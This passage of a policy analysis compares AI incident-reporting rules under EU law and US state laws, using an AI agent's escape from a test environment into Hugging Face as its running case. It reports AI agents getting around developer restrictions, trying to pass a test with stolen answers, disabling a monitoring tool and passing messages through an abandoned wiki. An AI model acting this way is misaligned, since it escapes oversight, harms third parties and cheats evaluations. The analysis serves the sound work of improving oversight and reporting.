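When an AI agent escapes its test environment through a software flaw, the flaw is the easiest part of the incident to share, because cybersecurity already has channels for sharing vulnerabilities. ENISA launched a European vulnerability database in 2025, and the flaw can be listed there like any other. No comparable channel exists for sharing why the model looked for a way out and which safeguards failed to stop it. Other developers probably need that information more, since they can repair the software and still have a model that will search for the next flaw.

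### The OECD framework and public databases

Public sources fill some of this gap. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, has published a common reporting framework with 29 criteria, which it hopes governments and companies worldwide will use. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the framework covers the setting in which people used the system, how autonomous the system was and whether several systems interacted. It also covers whether the AI caused the harm directly or contributed to it, and whether human error, misuse or excessive trust in the system played a part.

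The Commission's template for high-risk systems is narrower. It focuses on details that identify the product, such as its serial number and software version, and has open questions about what went wrong and why. That is enough for a regulator who wants to find the product and follow up. But someone comparing 200 incidents would prefer the OECD's fixed categories, because free text is slow to analyse and companies may describe the same failure differently.

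The OECD also defines an AI incident more broadly than the AI Act defines a serious incident. Under the OECD's definition, harm to health doesn't have to be serious, and a disruption of critical infrastructure doesn't have to be irreversible. The 10-hour blackout from the earlier example, in which an AI system for balancing the grid failed, would therefore count as an incident, though the Act wouldn't require the provider to report it. The definition also expressly includes harm from the development of AI systems, so it applies whether or not a model is on the market.

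Several public collections of incidents exist, with different methods:

| Collection | Where it finds incidents | Does it include near misses? |
|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Incidents Monitor | Reputable news media | Not as incidents |
| AI Incident Database | Media reports and public submissions | Yes |
| AIAAIC Repository | Media reports and public submissions | Yes, if the event became public |

Anyone can use these collections, and researchers have already learned from them. Sidhu and colleagues cite work that compares the risks developers expected with the harms that occurred, and other work on how companies respond after an incident. No official EU source currently makes such research possible for general-purpose models.

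However, the databases have some of the same weaknesses as CIRAS. A count can rise because journalists have become more interested in AI or volunteers have submitted more cases. The AI Incident Database ranks its contributors on a leaderboard to encourage submissions. It offers several classification schemes, because reasonable people may classify the same incident differently, but nobody has applied any of them to the whole database. The people who run the databases can seldom see a company's internal logs, so the databases are better at recording what happened than at explaining it.

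The AI Office could make both kinds of record more useful by adding the OECD's main categories to its own template. Researchers could then compare official summaries with the public databases, if the office publishes any summaries.

### Confidentiality or publication?

Confidentiality makes companies more willing to report and to be frank. In the earlier invented example, if publication raised the cost of a report from €2 million to €3 million, the break-even chance of exposure would rise from 10% to 15%, so more companies would have an incentive to hide incidents. Publishing details of a failed safeguard could also help people get around it.

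But secrecy can also hurt honest companies. Arnold and Llerena point out that when disclosure is voluntary, companies that explain an incident attract more scrutiny than those that say little. If the AI Office published a short account of every serious incident, candid companies would no longer stand out. Other developers could also avoid repeating the same mistakes, which matters because several companies run similar tests on similar models.

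ENISA's solution, anonymous totals, would not work well for AI. Arnold and Llerena suggest that laws could let companies combine and anonymise their reports. This is reasonable for minor events, but if only a dozen companies provide the most capable models, a yearly total of four serious incidents is too small to show trends. Readers would also soon identify the platform in an anonymous account of a break-in if it were well known.

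How much to publish should depend on whether outsiders already know about the incident. When a model enters another organisation's systems, the victim knows and the story will probably come out, so an official account does the developer little further harm. The AI Office should warn other developers immediately, and publish a named summary once the developer has fixed the problem. The summary could leave out training methods and anything that would help an attacker.

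Reports of failures inside a company need more protection, because those failures are the easiest to hide. These reports are also easier to anonymise. If the AI Office reported that an agent had disabled a monitoring tool on its developer's internal network, readers couldn't tell which of a dozen companies it meant, but engineers at the other companies would know what to check.

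## One incident, several reporting duties

An AI agent that breaks into another company's network can trigger reporting duties under NIS2, the AI Act and three other EU laws. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to report breaches of personal data. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers banks, insurers and other financial companies, which report under it instead of NIS2. The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) covers makers of software and connected devices, whose reporting duty was due to start in September 2026.

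### A worked example

Suppose an agent leaves its developer's test environment and enters a cloud company's network. The company stores patient records for a hospital, runs a bank's payment system and sells a backup program that customers install on their own computers. The agent copies some patient records and the contact details of the company's customers. It also crashes the payment system and reaches the backup program's update servers, where an intruder could plant malicious code.

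| Who may have to report | Law | Recipient | Deadlines | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud company | NIS2 | CSIRT or competent authority | 24 hours, 72 hours, one month | National |
| Cloud company | CRA | CSIRT and ENISA | 24 hours, 72 hours, one month | On ENISA's CRA platform |
| Cloud company, for its customers' contact details | GDPR | Data protection authority | 72 hours | National |
| Hospital, for the patient records | GDPR | Data protection authority | 72 hours | National |
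| Bank | DORA | Financial supervisor | 4 hours after classifying the incident as major and at most 24 hours after becoming aware; then 72 hours and one month | EU-wide |
| AI developer | AI Act, Article 55 | AI Office | "Without undue delay"; 5 days under the Code of Practice | Commission template |

The cloud company alone may have to file seven documents in about a month: three under NIS2, three under the CRA and one under the GDPR. It must also tell the hospital about the breach of patient records. The law firm Taylor Wessing explains that a company handling personal data for someone else must report every breach to that customer, however small the risk.

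The bank has the shortest deadline. If the cloud company discovers the intruder at 9:00 and tells the bank at 15:00, and the bank classifies the outage as major at 18:00, the bank's first report is due at 22:00. The financial supervisor could then know about the outage 11 hours before the cloud company has to send its early warning to the CSIRT.

The AI developer probably has to file only one report, and only if the AI Act covers a model that is still in testing. If the agent transferred patient records to the developer's servers, the data protection authority would also question the developer, but it is unclear whether the developer would have to report a breach of its own.

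### What each authority is missing

The cloud company and the developer each know facts that the other's authority needs:

| Question | Who can answer it | Who needs the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Was the intruder a person or an AI agent? | Developer | CSIRT |
| Does the agent still have access, and did it enter other networks? | Developer | CSIRT |
| Does the developer still have copies of the records? | Developer | Data protection authority |
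| Whose records did the agent open? | Cloud company and hospital | AI Office |
| Did the agent damage anything beyond repair? | Cloud company and bank | AI Office |

The last two answers also help determine whether the incident is serious under the AI Act. The developer can see from its logs that the agent sent commands to a payment system, but it probably can't see whether the bank ever recovered its data. A developer that has not signed the Code could conclude in good faith that it has nothing to report, even though the CSIRT already has a file showing serious harm.

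Neither Article 23 of NIS2 nor Article 55 of the AI Act requires the CSIRT and the AI Office to exchange their reports. The two bodies might still do so, but only if one of them realises that the other has a report about the same incident. Hugging Face recognised that its intruder was an AI agent, but a victim with less expertise might not have.

### What the overlap costs

There is plenty of evidence that companies dislike overlapping duties, but much less on how much time and money the overlap takes. The complaints about unnecessary burdens in the Commission's 2020 consultation are opinions and cannot be converted into hours or euros.

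The Commission returned to the problem in November 2025 with the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. The *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) describes a meeting that October where industry representatives worried about the time incident response staff spend on reports during an emergency. Losing that time is a more serious problem than the paperwork itself, because the cloud company's best technicians may be filling in forms while the agent is still in the network.

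The proposal's headline savings figure covers changes to cookie banners and data-sharing rules as well as incident reporting, so it is of little use for judging a reporting portal. According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*, the proposal would save at least €1 billion a year plus €1 billion in one-off costs, for a total of at least €5 billion over three years. Those parts add up to only €4 billion unless the annual savings are well above the minimum.

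The cost of building a portal is clearer. The European Commission's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a February presentation to governments, estimates that a portal run by ENISA would cost €6 million to develop, plus €500,000 for each additional law, and need the equivalent of eight full-time staff. It estimates that a national platform for only two or three laws would cost between €150,000 and €1.5 million and need two to four staff, though a complex one could cost more.

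If all 27 countries built their own platforms, they would spend about €4 million to €40 million and need 54 to 108 staff, so a shared portal would probably be cheaper to run. But the Commission was defending its own proposal, and countries that already have a platform can't recover what they spent on it.

### How the single-entry point would work

The Commission's remedy is a single-entry point, a website run by ENISA on the principle of "report once, share many". It would accept reports under NIS2, the GDPR, DORA and two narrower laws, on the resilience of critical organisations and on electronic identification. ENISA would build it on the CRA's reporting platform. A company would use it in four steps:

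1. The company works out which laws apply and whether the incident meets each law's threshold. The portal doesn't do this for it.
2. It enters the facts once, and can return to add more for the later stages.
3. ENISA's system checks the format and forwards the relevant information to each authority.
4. The authorities contact the company directly, as they do now.

In the example, the cloud company would no longer have to describe the same break-in on several websites. A related change would let a CRA report count as a NIS2 report if it contained the necessary information, which could reduce the company's seven documents to four. The company would still have to tell the hospital separately, and the developer would still report to the AI Office through another channel.

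The Omnibus would also give organisations 96 hours instead of 72 to report a breach under the GDPR, and would require a report only if the breach was likely to put people at high risk. Currently, any likely risk is enough. The hospital would very likely still have to report the stolen patient records, but the cloud company probably would not have to report a breach of a list of business contacts. These changes would take effect only once the portal was running.

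The longer deadline gives companies some extra time but doesn't simplify reporting much. Today the GDPR report and the main NIS2 notification are due at the same time if the company becomes aware of both incidents at once. Under the proposal, the cloud company would have deadlines at 24, 72 and 96 hours.

DIGITALEUROPE's *Digital omnibus* (2026) supports the portal but objects that the Commission changed how companies report and mostly left unchanged what they must report and when. It calls for a common 72-hour deadline that starts only when a company has confirmed the incident, and one core form with a few optional fields for each law. The common form is a good idea. The common deadline would spare companies some hasty reports, but a CSIRT could learn of an active intruder two days later than it does now, or later still if the company was slow to confirm the break-in.

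ENISA would have 18 months after the law entered into force to build the portal and test it for each law it would serve. The Commission would then assess whether the portal was reliable and secure. If the Commission found problems, companies would not have to use the portal until 24 months after the law entered into force.

### Why governments objected

France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden criticised the plan in March 2026. Their *Non-Paper on Single Entry point for incident notifications* (Council of the EU, 2026) argues that reporting is part of how a CSIRT helps a victim. National teams have spent years earning companies' trust, and the six governments feared that an EU portal would undermine it. They also pointed out that most organisations operate in only one country or a few, so the portal would complicate reporting for them.

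They also worried about security. A portal that collected information about the weaknesses of organisations in 27 countries would be an attractive target, and a failure could interrupt reporting in all of them. They proposed that ENISA run only a website that tells companies where to report and collects no reports itself.

The objection about losing contact with victims is easier to answer. In its February presentation, the Commission described the portal as a channel for passing on reports and promised that national authorities could still assign case numbers and offer help. Countries could also connect their existing platforms to it. A hospital under attack would probably phone its CSIRT anyway, and the team could call back as soon as the report arrived.

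Securing the portal is harder. ENISA has presented designs with no central storage, which would limit what an attacker could steal. But even a portal that stores nothing has to handle each report briefly, so someone who controlled it might be able to read reports as they passed through. DIGITALEUROPE shares this concern and wants ENISA to get more money to deal with it.

However, in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a collection of national comments, Luxembourg welcomed the portal on condition that it worked with the country's own tools. One of these is SERIMA, an open-source platform that can accept reports under several laws. Luxembourg's regulator also asked ENISA to plan for reports that reach the wrong authority, a problem it knew from running SERIMA.

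CENTR (2026), an association of registries that manage national internet domains, such as .de, argues for national portals instead of an EU one. An EU company typically reports to the authorities of the country where it is established, even if it has customers everywhere, so an EU portal would mainly help companies from outside the EU. This is a good argument about reporting in several countries, but a company in a single country still has to report under several laws and needs some kind of portal to avoid submitting the same information repeatedly. CENTR admits that few governments have built a national portal, although NIS2's recitals already encourage them to.

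### Where the proposal stands

The Council had planned to agree its position in June 2026. AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus* recounts that it took the proposal off the agenda after a group led by Germany asked for more time. The member states agreed on a position on 21 October. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that they rejected the EU portal in favour of an entry point in each country and steps towards more uniform notification rules.

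It is not clear how much a national entry point would have to do. During the negotiations, Spain opposed a more precise definition because it might exclude existing national systems, according to comments published by the Council of the European Union. CENTR warned in July that some governments wanted to provide only "information points". If that view prevails, the cloud company could get a page of links but still have to file the same seven documents.

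The European Parliament seemed more inclined to keep the EU portal, according to CENTR's reading of a draft from that summer. The two institutions can't start negotiating until the Parliament adopts its position, which it had not done by late October. EU leaders had asked for agreement on all such packages before the end of 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), but this package is now very unlikely to meet that deadline. If the law entered into force on 1 July 2027 with the Commission's portal intact, companies would have to start using the portal in January 2029, or in July 2029 if the Commission found problems.

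Governments have made faster progress on forms. In May 2026 they agreed on common NIS2 templates, which are not yet binding, but the European Commission plans to make them mandatory for all member states. Mandatory templates would help companies that report in several countries, whatever is decided about portals. The cloud company in the example would still need separate forms for its other reports.

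### High-risk AI systems and Article 73(9)

The Commission's proposal leaves AI Act reports out of the portal. DIGITALEUROPE asked for them to be included because AI incidents can also concern security or safety. Luxembourg's regulator made the same request. It supervises most NIS2 sectors and also enforces the AI Act's product rules, so it could receive two reports about one incident through two systems.

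The AI Act already partly reduces duplicate reporting for high-risk systems. If another EU law imposes equivalent reporting duties on the provider of an Annex III system, such as a hiring tool, Article 73(9) requires the provider to report under the AI Act only incidents that infringe fundamental rights. Article 73(10) has a similar rule for medical devices.

Suppose a bank develops its own credit-scoring system, and DORA's reporting rules count as equivalent to the AI Act's. Under the AI Act, the bank then wouldn't have to report a fault that causes serious damage to property. It would still have to report that the system was rejecting applicants from certain neighbourhoods on a large scale, because a financial supervisor that asks about outages would probably never hear about the discrimination.

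This division is sensible, but it depends on the word "equivalent", and the paragraph does not list the laws that qualify. DORA and NIS2 focus on the security of computer systems and the disruption of services. An AI system can injure someone while every server works normally and no one has broken in. If regulators treated a cybersecurity law as equivalent in such a case, the provider might not have to report the injury to anyone. The Commission should therefore limit the exemption to the kinds of harm the other law covers.

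### What general-purpose models need

Article 73(9) would not help with the escaped agent. It doesn't apply to reports about general-purpose models under Article 55, and it addresses cases where one company must file two similar reports. Here the cloud company and the developer each file one report with their own authority. Each report contains information the other lacks, so the authorities need both reports and a way to connect them.

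A shared portal could automatically compare the internet addresses that a developer's agent had used with those from which a cloud company's intruder had connected. It could then alert both authorities to a match, even if the cloud company did not know that an AI was involved. The Commission estimates that each additional law would cost €500,000, so adding AI incidents to the portal would cost about as much as one moderately expensive national platform. An EU portal would also suit general-purpose models better than 27 national ones, because providers of these models report to an EU authority.

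But the few companies that provide the most capable models don't need an elaborate website to reach the AI Office. A portal that sent details of failed safeguards to several authorities would also increase the risk of a leak and make developers' lawyers more cautious. The EU portal is unlikely to open before 2029, if it opens at all, and the AI Office needs something sooner.

It would be better to start by requiring the AI Office and the CSIRTs to exchange information. When a developer reports that its agent entered someone else's system, the AI Office should notify the CSIRT in the victim's country the same day. The CSIRT would need only the addresses, the times and a contact at the developer, so the AI Office would not have to share details of the safeguards. In return, the CSIRT should tell the AI Office what damage the victim found.

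The exchange also has to work when the victim reports first. The European Commission could add a question to the mandatory NIS2 form asking whether the victim suspects that an AI agent was involved. Its *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) already calls for collecting uniform data on ransomware attacks, so asking about a particular kind of threat would not be unusual. Many victims would answer that they don't know, but a "yes" would give the AI Office a reason to ask a dozen developers whether the agent was theirs.

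## US state laws and proposals for AI incident reporting

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google answer to the AI Office because they sell their models in Europe, but they are American companies, and three US states now have their own reporting laws. California's SB 53 is in force, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 start on 1 January 2027. All three require developers to report a "critical safety incident" and define the term in the same way. It is doubtful whether that definition covers the Hugging Face intrusion.

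### What the three laws require

California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). New York's governor signed the final RAISE Act on 27 March 2026 (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The Illinois law was signed on 6 July 2026 (Greenberg Traurig, *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, 2026). Hugging Face announced the break-in ten days later, so none of the three legislatures could consider that case when drafting its law.

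The laws apply to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A company becomes a frontier developer once it has "initiated the training" of such a model, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The duty to report doesn't depend on the model's release, so the dispute over unreleased models under the EU's AI Act should not arise here.

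A critical safety incident is any of these events:

- Someone accesses, changes or copies a model's weights without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk".

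A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

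This is a very high threshold. If a spy copied the weights of a leading model, the developer would not have to report the theft under this definition until somebody got hurt. The EU's Code of Practice gives a signatory five days to report the same theft.

The laws differ more in their procedures, which for the later two appear in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*:

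| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| Normal deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to the police or another suitable authority | The same | The same |
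| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Who else may receive an incident report | Legislature, governor, federal government, state agencies | Other government bodies | Legislature, governor, federal government, state agencies |
| First annual summary | 2027 | 2028 | By 1 January 2029 |

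Many of the Illinois duties begin only in 2028, but the section on incident reports sets no later start date, so it very likely applies as soon as the law takes effect.

The 72-hour deadlines also depend on when the 72 hours start. Suppose a developer's engineers have the essential facts on Monday, and its lawyers conclude on Friday that a critical safety incident has occurred. In Illinois, the period starts when the developer learns facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so the report is due on Thursday, before the lawyers have finished. New York's law has the same test but also allows 72 hours from a "determination", which could move the deadline to the following Monday. New York's office should state that the earlier date counts, so that slow legal advice does not extend the deadline.

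The 24-hour rule will seldom produce an early warning, because it applies only to critical safety incidents, and most kinds of critical safety incident require somebody to have been harmed already. The main exception is deception by the model. In most other cases, a report within 24 hours could only help prevent further harm.

The penalties apply only to large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must also report incidents, but faces no penalty under these laws if it doesn't. For a company just above the revenue threshold, a $1 million penalty is about 0.2% of revenue, while the AI Act's maximum penalty is at least 3%.

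On the state forms, a developer gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The whole report could be one paragraph, without a root cause or a plan to fix the problem. Members of the public can use the same form, which is an improvement on the AI Office's complaint tool because they don't have to allege that a company broke the law. But they still have to explain why the event is a critical safety incident, and the agencies have no duty to read the public's reports.

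### Where the reports can go

All three laws exempt incident reports from public records requests. They allow but do not require agencies to forward the reports within government. Before forwarding a report, officials in California and Illinois must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security, while New York leaves this to its office's discretion.

Large developers must also submit a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their own models. A near miss is more likely to appear in these summaries than in an incident report. Yet California and Illinois restrict access to the summaries to staff with a specific need to know, and their clauses allowing officials to forward incident reports, unlike New York's, don't mention the summaries. Arnold and Llerena object to such limits because the federal government usually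 takes the lead on national security and often has expertise that states lack.

They also warn that if the duty to report depends on an assessment with no minimum standard, a developer has an incentive to assess its risks less rigorously, or not at all. The state laws reduce this problem somewhat, because a large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses risks from internal use and can face a penalty for not following it. But the developer writes the framework itself and can commit to little in it.

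Employees are another possible source of information. California and Illinois protect staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they disclose a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. New York dropped whistleblower protections and outside audits from its final law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Even in California, an engineer who had seen an escape like the one at OpenAI might not be protected. If the escape was not a critical safety incident, the company's failure to report it was not a violation, and the engineer would have to show a danger on the scale of 50 deaths.

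### Does the definition cover the Hugging Face intrusion?

Only California's law was in force in July 2026, when OpenAI's models left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. But the definitions match, so the answer would be the same in all three states.

The intrusion injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. It was a loss of control in the ordinary sense, but under the laws, a loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone. The remaining possibility is deception by the model, which Arnold and Llerena examine one element at a time.

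The first question is whether the models used deceptive techniques against OpenAI. They got around its restrictions and tried to complete its test with stolen answers, which could be called an attempt to deceive the examiner. But getting around a control does not necessarily involve deception. The models may have been using every available means of solving the task, and nothing public shows whether they tried to hide what they were doing. The case for deception would be much stronger if the logs, which OpenAI holds, showed that an agent had disguised its traffic or deleted records.

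The next element is the exception for evaluations. OpenAI was testing how well the models could carry out cyberattacks, with the usual safety filters turned off, so a lawyer could argue that the test produced the behavior it was designed to produce. Arnold and Llerena think the exception arguably doesn't apply, because the test called for hacking on a set task in a closed environment, not for an attack on a real company. Theirs is the better reading, because the exception is meant to spare developers from reporting tests that work, and a test hasn't worked if the model leaves the test environment.

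Finally, the incident must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest element to satisfy, because the harm was so far from mass injury and nearly every improvement in a model's abilities raises the potential damage a little. They may be too pessimistic, and the deception element seems harder to satisfy. The laws' definition of catastrophic risk names unsupervised cyberattacks and evading a developer's control, and this incident involved both. A model's unaided break-in to a company through an unknown software flaw is also some evidence of what it could do to a hospital.

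A company has to report only if every element is met, which favours not reporting. Suppose its lawyer thinks there is a 50% chance that the deception element is met, 60% for the evaluation element and 50% for catastrophic risk. If these judgements are independent, the chance that the company has to report is 15%. The lawyer can therefore doubt that a report is required without having a strong argument on any single element.

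Deciding whether a model deceived anyone, or whether its behaviour points to a greater danger, also takes an investigation. Arnold and Llerena argue that requiring such findings before a report is backwards, because the purpose of a report is to produce this information. NIS2 avoids much of the problem by starting from whether someone has compromised the company's systems, which the company can usually establish within a day.

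The German wiki case fits the state laws even less well. The definition covers only deception of the developer, so it leaves out agents that reportedly deceived a website's security systems.

### Four years without a final rule

The US federal government has also had trouble with cybersecurity reporting law. Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022, after serious attacks such as the one on the fuel pipeline operator Colonial Pipeline. According to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026), the act's two main duties are to report a substantial cyber incident within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24 hours. Critical infrastructure organisations must send these reports to CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency.

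More than four years later, CISA still had not issued the final rule that these duties depended on. It had missed the statutory deadline and held further discussions with the affected industries, and a shutdown of its parent department had disrupted its schedule. In July 2026 CISA expected to finish by September. It sent the rule to the White House on 1 October, according to Paubox's *The CIRCIA final rule is at the White House* (2026). This gave companies a last chance to lobby, as the law firm Wiley pointed out in *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*. The White House review was still pending on 10 November, according to Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026). Meanwhile, CISA had improved its existing form so that reports would describe attackers' techniques in more detail.

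Congress settled the deadlines in 2022 but left much of the scope to CISA, including exactly which organisations must report. Scope is what companies fight over. *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (Poireault, 2026) described key details as uncertain as late as 28 September.

Overlap with existing reporting requirements probably added to the delay. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* (2026) describes how one incident at a utility can require reports to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition. Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026) quotes the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, as saying that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the rule to existing requirements. Reducing overlap is worthwhile, since European companies also complain about it. But an imperfect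 reporting duty in 2023 would have given CISA three years of reports showing where the scope was too wide or too narrow.

Legislators should not put every detail in the statute. California's SB 53 comes close to doing so, and its definition of an incident was out of date within seven months of taking effect. The Office of Emergency Services can adopt regulations to recognise equivalent federal rules, but the law gives it no general power to change what counts as a critical safety incident. The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates each year to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but it has no such duty for the definition of an incident.

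California had received better advice in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), prepared at the governor's request. The report recommended adverse event reporting and mechanisms for adapting thresholds, including by replacing the measure a threshold is based on where necessary.

New York's approach is the most promising of these. The statute itself imposes the duty to report, which begins on 1 January 2027 whether or not the new office has written any rules. The office may then adopt regulations and consider additional reporting requirements, including for information after an incident. Similarly, NIS2's general definition binds hospitals and power companies without detailed thresholds from the Commission.

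New York's office could therefore ask developers to report intrusions like the one at Hugging Face. A developer might object that the office was rewriting the legislature's definition rather than implementing it, and a court could agree. The office would face less legal risk if it left the definition of a critical safety incident unchanged and required a separate, less demanding report for intrusions. Developers would then have some reason to complain, because the three states would no longer impose identical duties. But the shared definition covers so little that losing this uniformity seems justified.

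### One recipient or two?

Most governments have not yet chosen a design for AI incident reporting, so they can still decide what their system is for. In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) assessed 24 countries using public information up to August 2026. They found that fewer than 30% (at most seven) had relatively stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses.

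Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, argue that the choice between learning and accountability should come first. They reviewed incident reporting in nine US industries, including aviation, nuclear power and pesticides, and identified seven design choices, such as who reports, whether near misses count and who learns the reporter's identity. Systems that serve both learning and accountability are rare in practice because the two goals usually call for opposite design choices. For example, a pilot will describe a mistake more freely to someone who can't impose a fine. Wei and Heim conclude that a government that wants both may need separate systems. British experience supports this conclusion, since the NCSC, which doesn't enforce the rules, heard about far more incidents in the regulated sectors than the regulators did.

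Wei and Heim also recommend collecting reports from many kinds of people, since each may know something different. The US Federal Aviation Administration runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of aviation workers. One study they cite estimated that the agency's systems captured 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added details to another 7%. That reporting rate is high, but a developer whose agent breaks into a hospital has much more reason to hide the incident than an airline has to hide a wildlife collision, for which it isn't blamed.

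With two systems for AI, developers could send a short mandatory notice to a regulator and give a frank account of the causes to a technical body that can't punish anyone. Keeping the two systems separate would be difficult. Once the regulator has the notice, it knows which company to question, and the company's lawyers will expect the technical body's file to leak or end up in court. British companies also needed the National Cyber Security Centre's help, which gave them a reason to call that AI developers lack. A technical body for AI would have to offer developers something in return, such as early access to lessons from other companies' incidents.

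Arnold and Llerena would give the agency that receives reports the power to write rules and investigate, and would have it share what it learns with legislators, federal agencies and allied governments. Those powers would get more facts out of a reluctant company, but they would again make one office responsible for both learning and accountability. These aims conflict, and which should take priority probably depends on the event. If an AI agent has entered someone else's network, the public needs an investigation more than the developer's goodwill. Goodwill matters more for a near miss inside the company, because nobody else may know that anything happened.

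### What should trigger a report?

Arnold and Llerena suggest requiring reports of information likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks. Their examples are unexpected events, signs of advanced abilities in fields such as biology and hacking, and failures of safety or security. They argue that the state laws could cover many more events because each report requires so little information. The narrow definition could still determine which events require longer and more burdensome disclosures.

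The Hugging Face intrusion would qualify on all three grounds. The wiki would also qualify, simply because nobody expected agents to exchange messages through an abandoned website. But "unexpected" is a very loose word for a statute. Developers see unexpected behaviour every week, and two companies with the same models could file very different numbers of reports, as happened with "significant" incidents under NIS1.

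Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes that developers write a "national security case" before releasing a frontier system. This would be a structured argument that the system does not pose a threat to national security, with evidence for each claim. Any event that weakens one of the claims would be a reportable incident.

Suppose a developer claims that its model can't help a technically skilled person without security training to find and exploit software flaws in realistic conditions. A year later, a customer's log shows the model giving a student exactly that help, though the student stops before causing any damage. The developer has to report it, and nobody needs to estimate what harm might have followed, because the developer has already stated in writing why this ability would matter. This avoids much of the guesswork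 involved in applying NIS2's phrase "capable of causing".

A weakness of this proposal is that the developer largely sets its own reporting threshold. A company that makes ten specific claims could have to report many more incidents than one that makes two vague claims. The conditions attached to a claim also affect what must be reported. OpenAI had turned off its usual safety filters for the test that led to the intrusion. If its case had relied on those filters, it could have argued that the intrusion did not undermine the case. A government that adopted this proposal would need to set minimum claims, such as that a model will not leave its test environment, and check that each case includes them.

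Ortega's regime also starts only at public release, to limit its scope, though Ortega notes that developers could in principle write such cases for internal use. Leaving out internal use is hard to defend after the summer of 2026. Arnold and Llerena expect developers to be the first and most sophisticated users of their own best models, often with fewer safeguards than customers get.

### How fast, and in how much detail?

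Ortega would require developers to give notice immediately, and at most 24 hours after discovering an incident, so that a government agency could coordinate an emergency response. Arnold and Llerena think many events, including ones like the Hugging Face breach, could have more relaxed deadlines. They would let a company that is busy containing an incident send a simple notice and explain later. They also favour periodic reports for much of the rest.

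For intrusions, Ortega's deadline is better, because a looser one helps the developer and harms the victim. When a claim slowly loses support over months of testing, one more day makes no difference to anybody, so Arnold and Llerena's periodic reports would suit such cases well. Developers could make these reports through the states' existing quarterly summaries, adding a list of near misses grouped by cause.

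A notice filed quickly can contain almost no information, but the later report needs a well-designed form. Sidhu and colleagues propose a reporting template together with guidelines on monitoring, which makes sense because a company can't report what it didn't record. They want companies to preserve technical context, including how people used the system, what its agents did, and any changes to their tasks or permissions. They also want companies to preserve organisational context, including which safeguards the company had documented, who approved changes, and how staff could raise a concern.

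The state forms include no request for organisational records, which are the records a company would least like to hand over. They could show, for example, that a manager approved wider internet access for an agent two days before it escaped.

A template doesn't establish which events should be reported, however. Sidhu and colleagues treat how to handle near misses as an open problem. They are less worried about competing ways of classifying incidents, since lists of causes and lists of harms serve different purposes and a database can use both. Competing legal definitions are a bigger problem because they determine who must report.

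### The proposals against the cybersecurity record

The first row of this table shows the approach that experience with NIS1, NIS2 and the British rules supports. The other rows show how the state laws and proposals compare.

| | Threshold | Deadline | Protection for reporters | Recipient's capacity | Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity record | A concrete event, judged by the harm it could cause | Brief warning within a day, explanation later | More than a promise that reporting is no admission of guilt | Specialists who can help or investigate | Quick warnings as well as totals |
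| State laws | Much too narrow | Slow in California, reasonable in the other two | Confidentiality; whistleblower rules in California and Illinois | Uncertain; developers pay the costs in New York and Illinois | Optional, plus yearly totals |
| Wei and Heim | Harm and near misses | Not one of the seven design choices | Strong if the learning body can't punish | Needs two competent bodies | Central to the learning system |
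| Ortega | Precise if the developer's claims are | 24 hours | Weak, since the same agency investigates and orders changes | Needs highly skilled staff | Strong, through improvements for all relevant developers |
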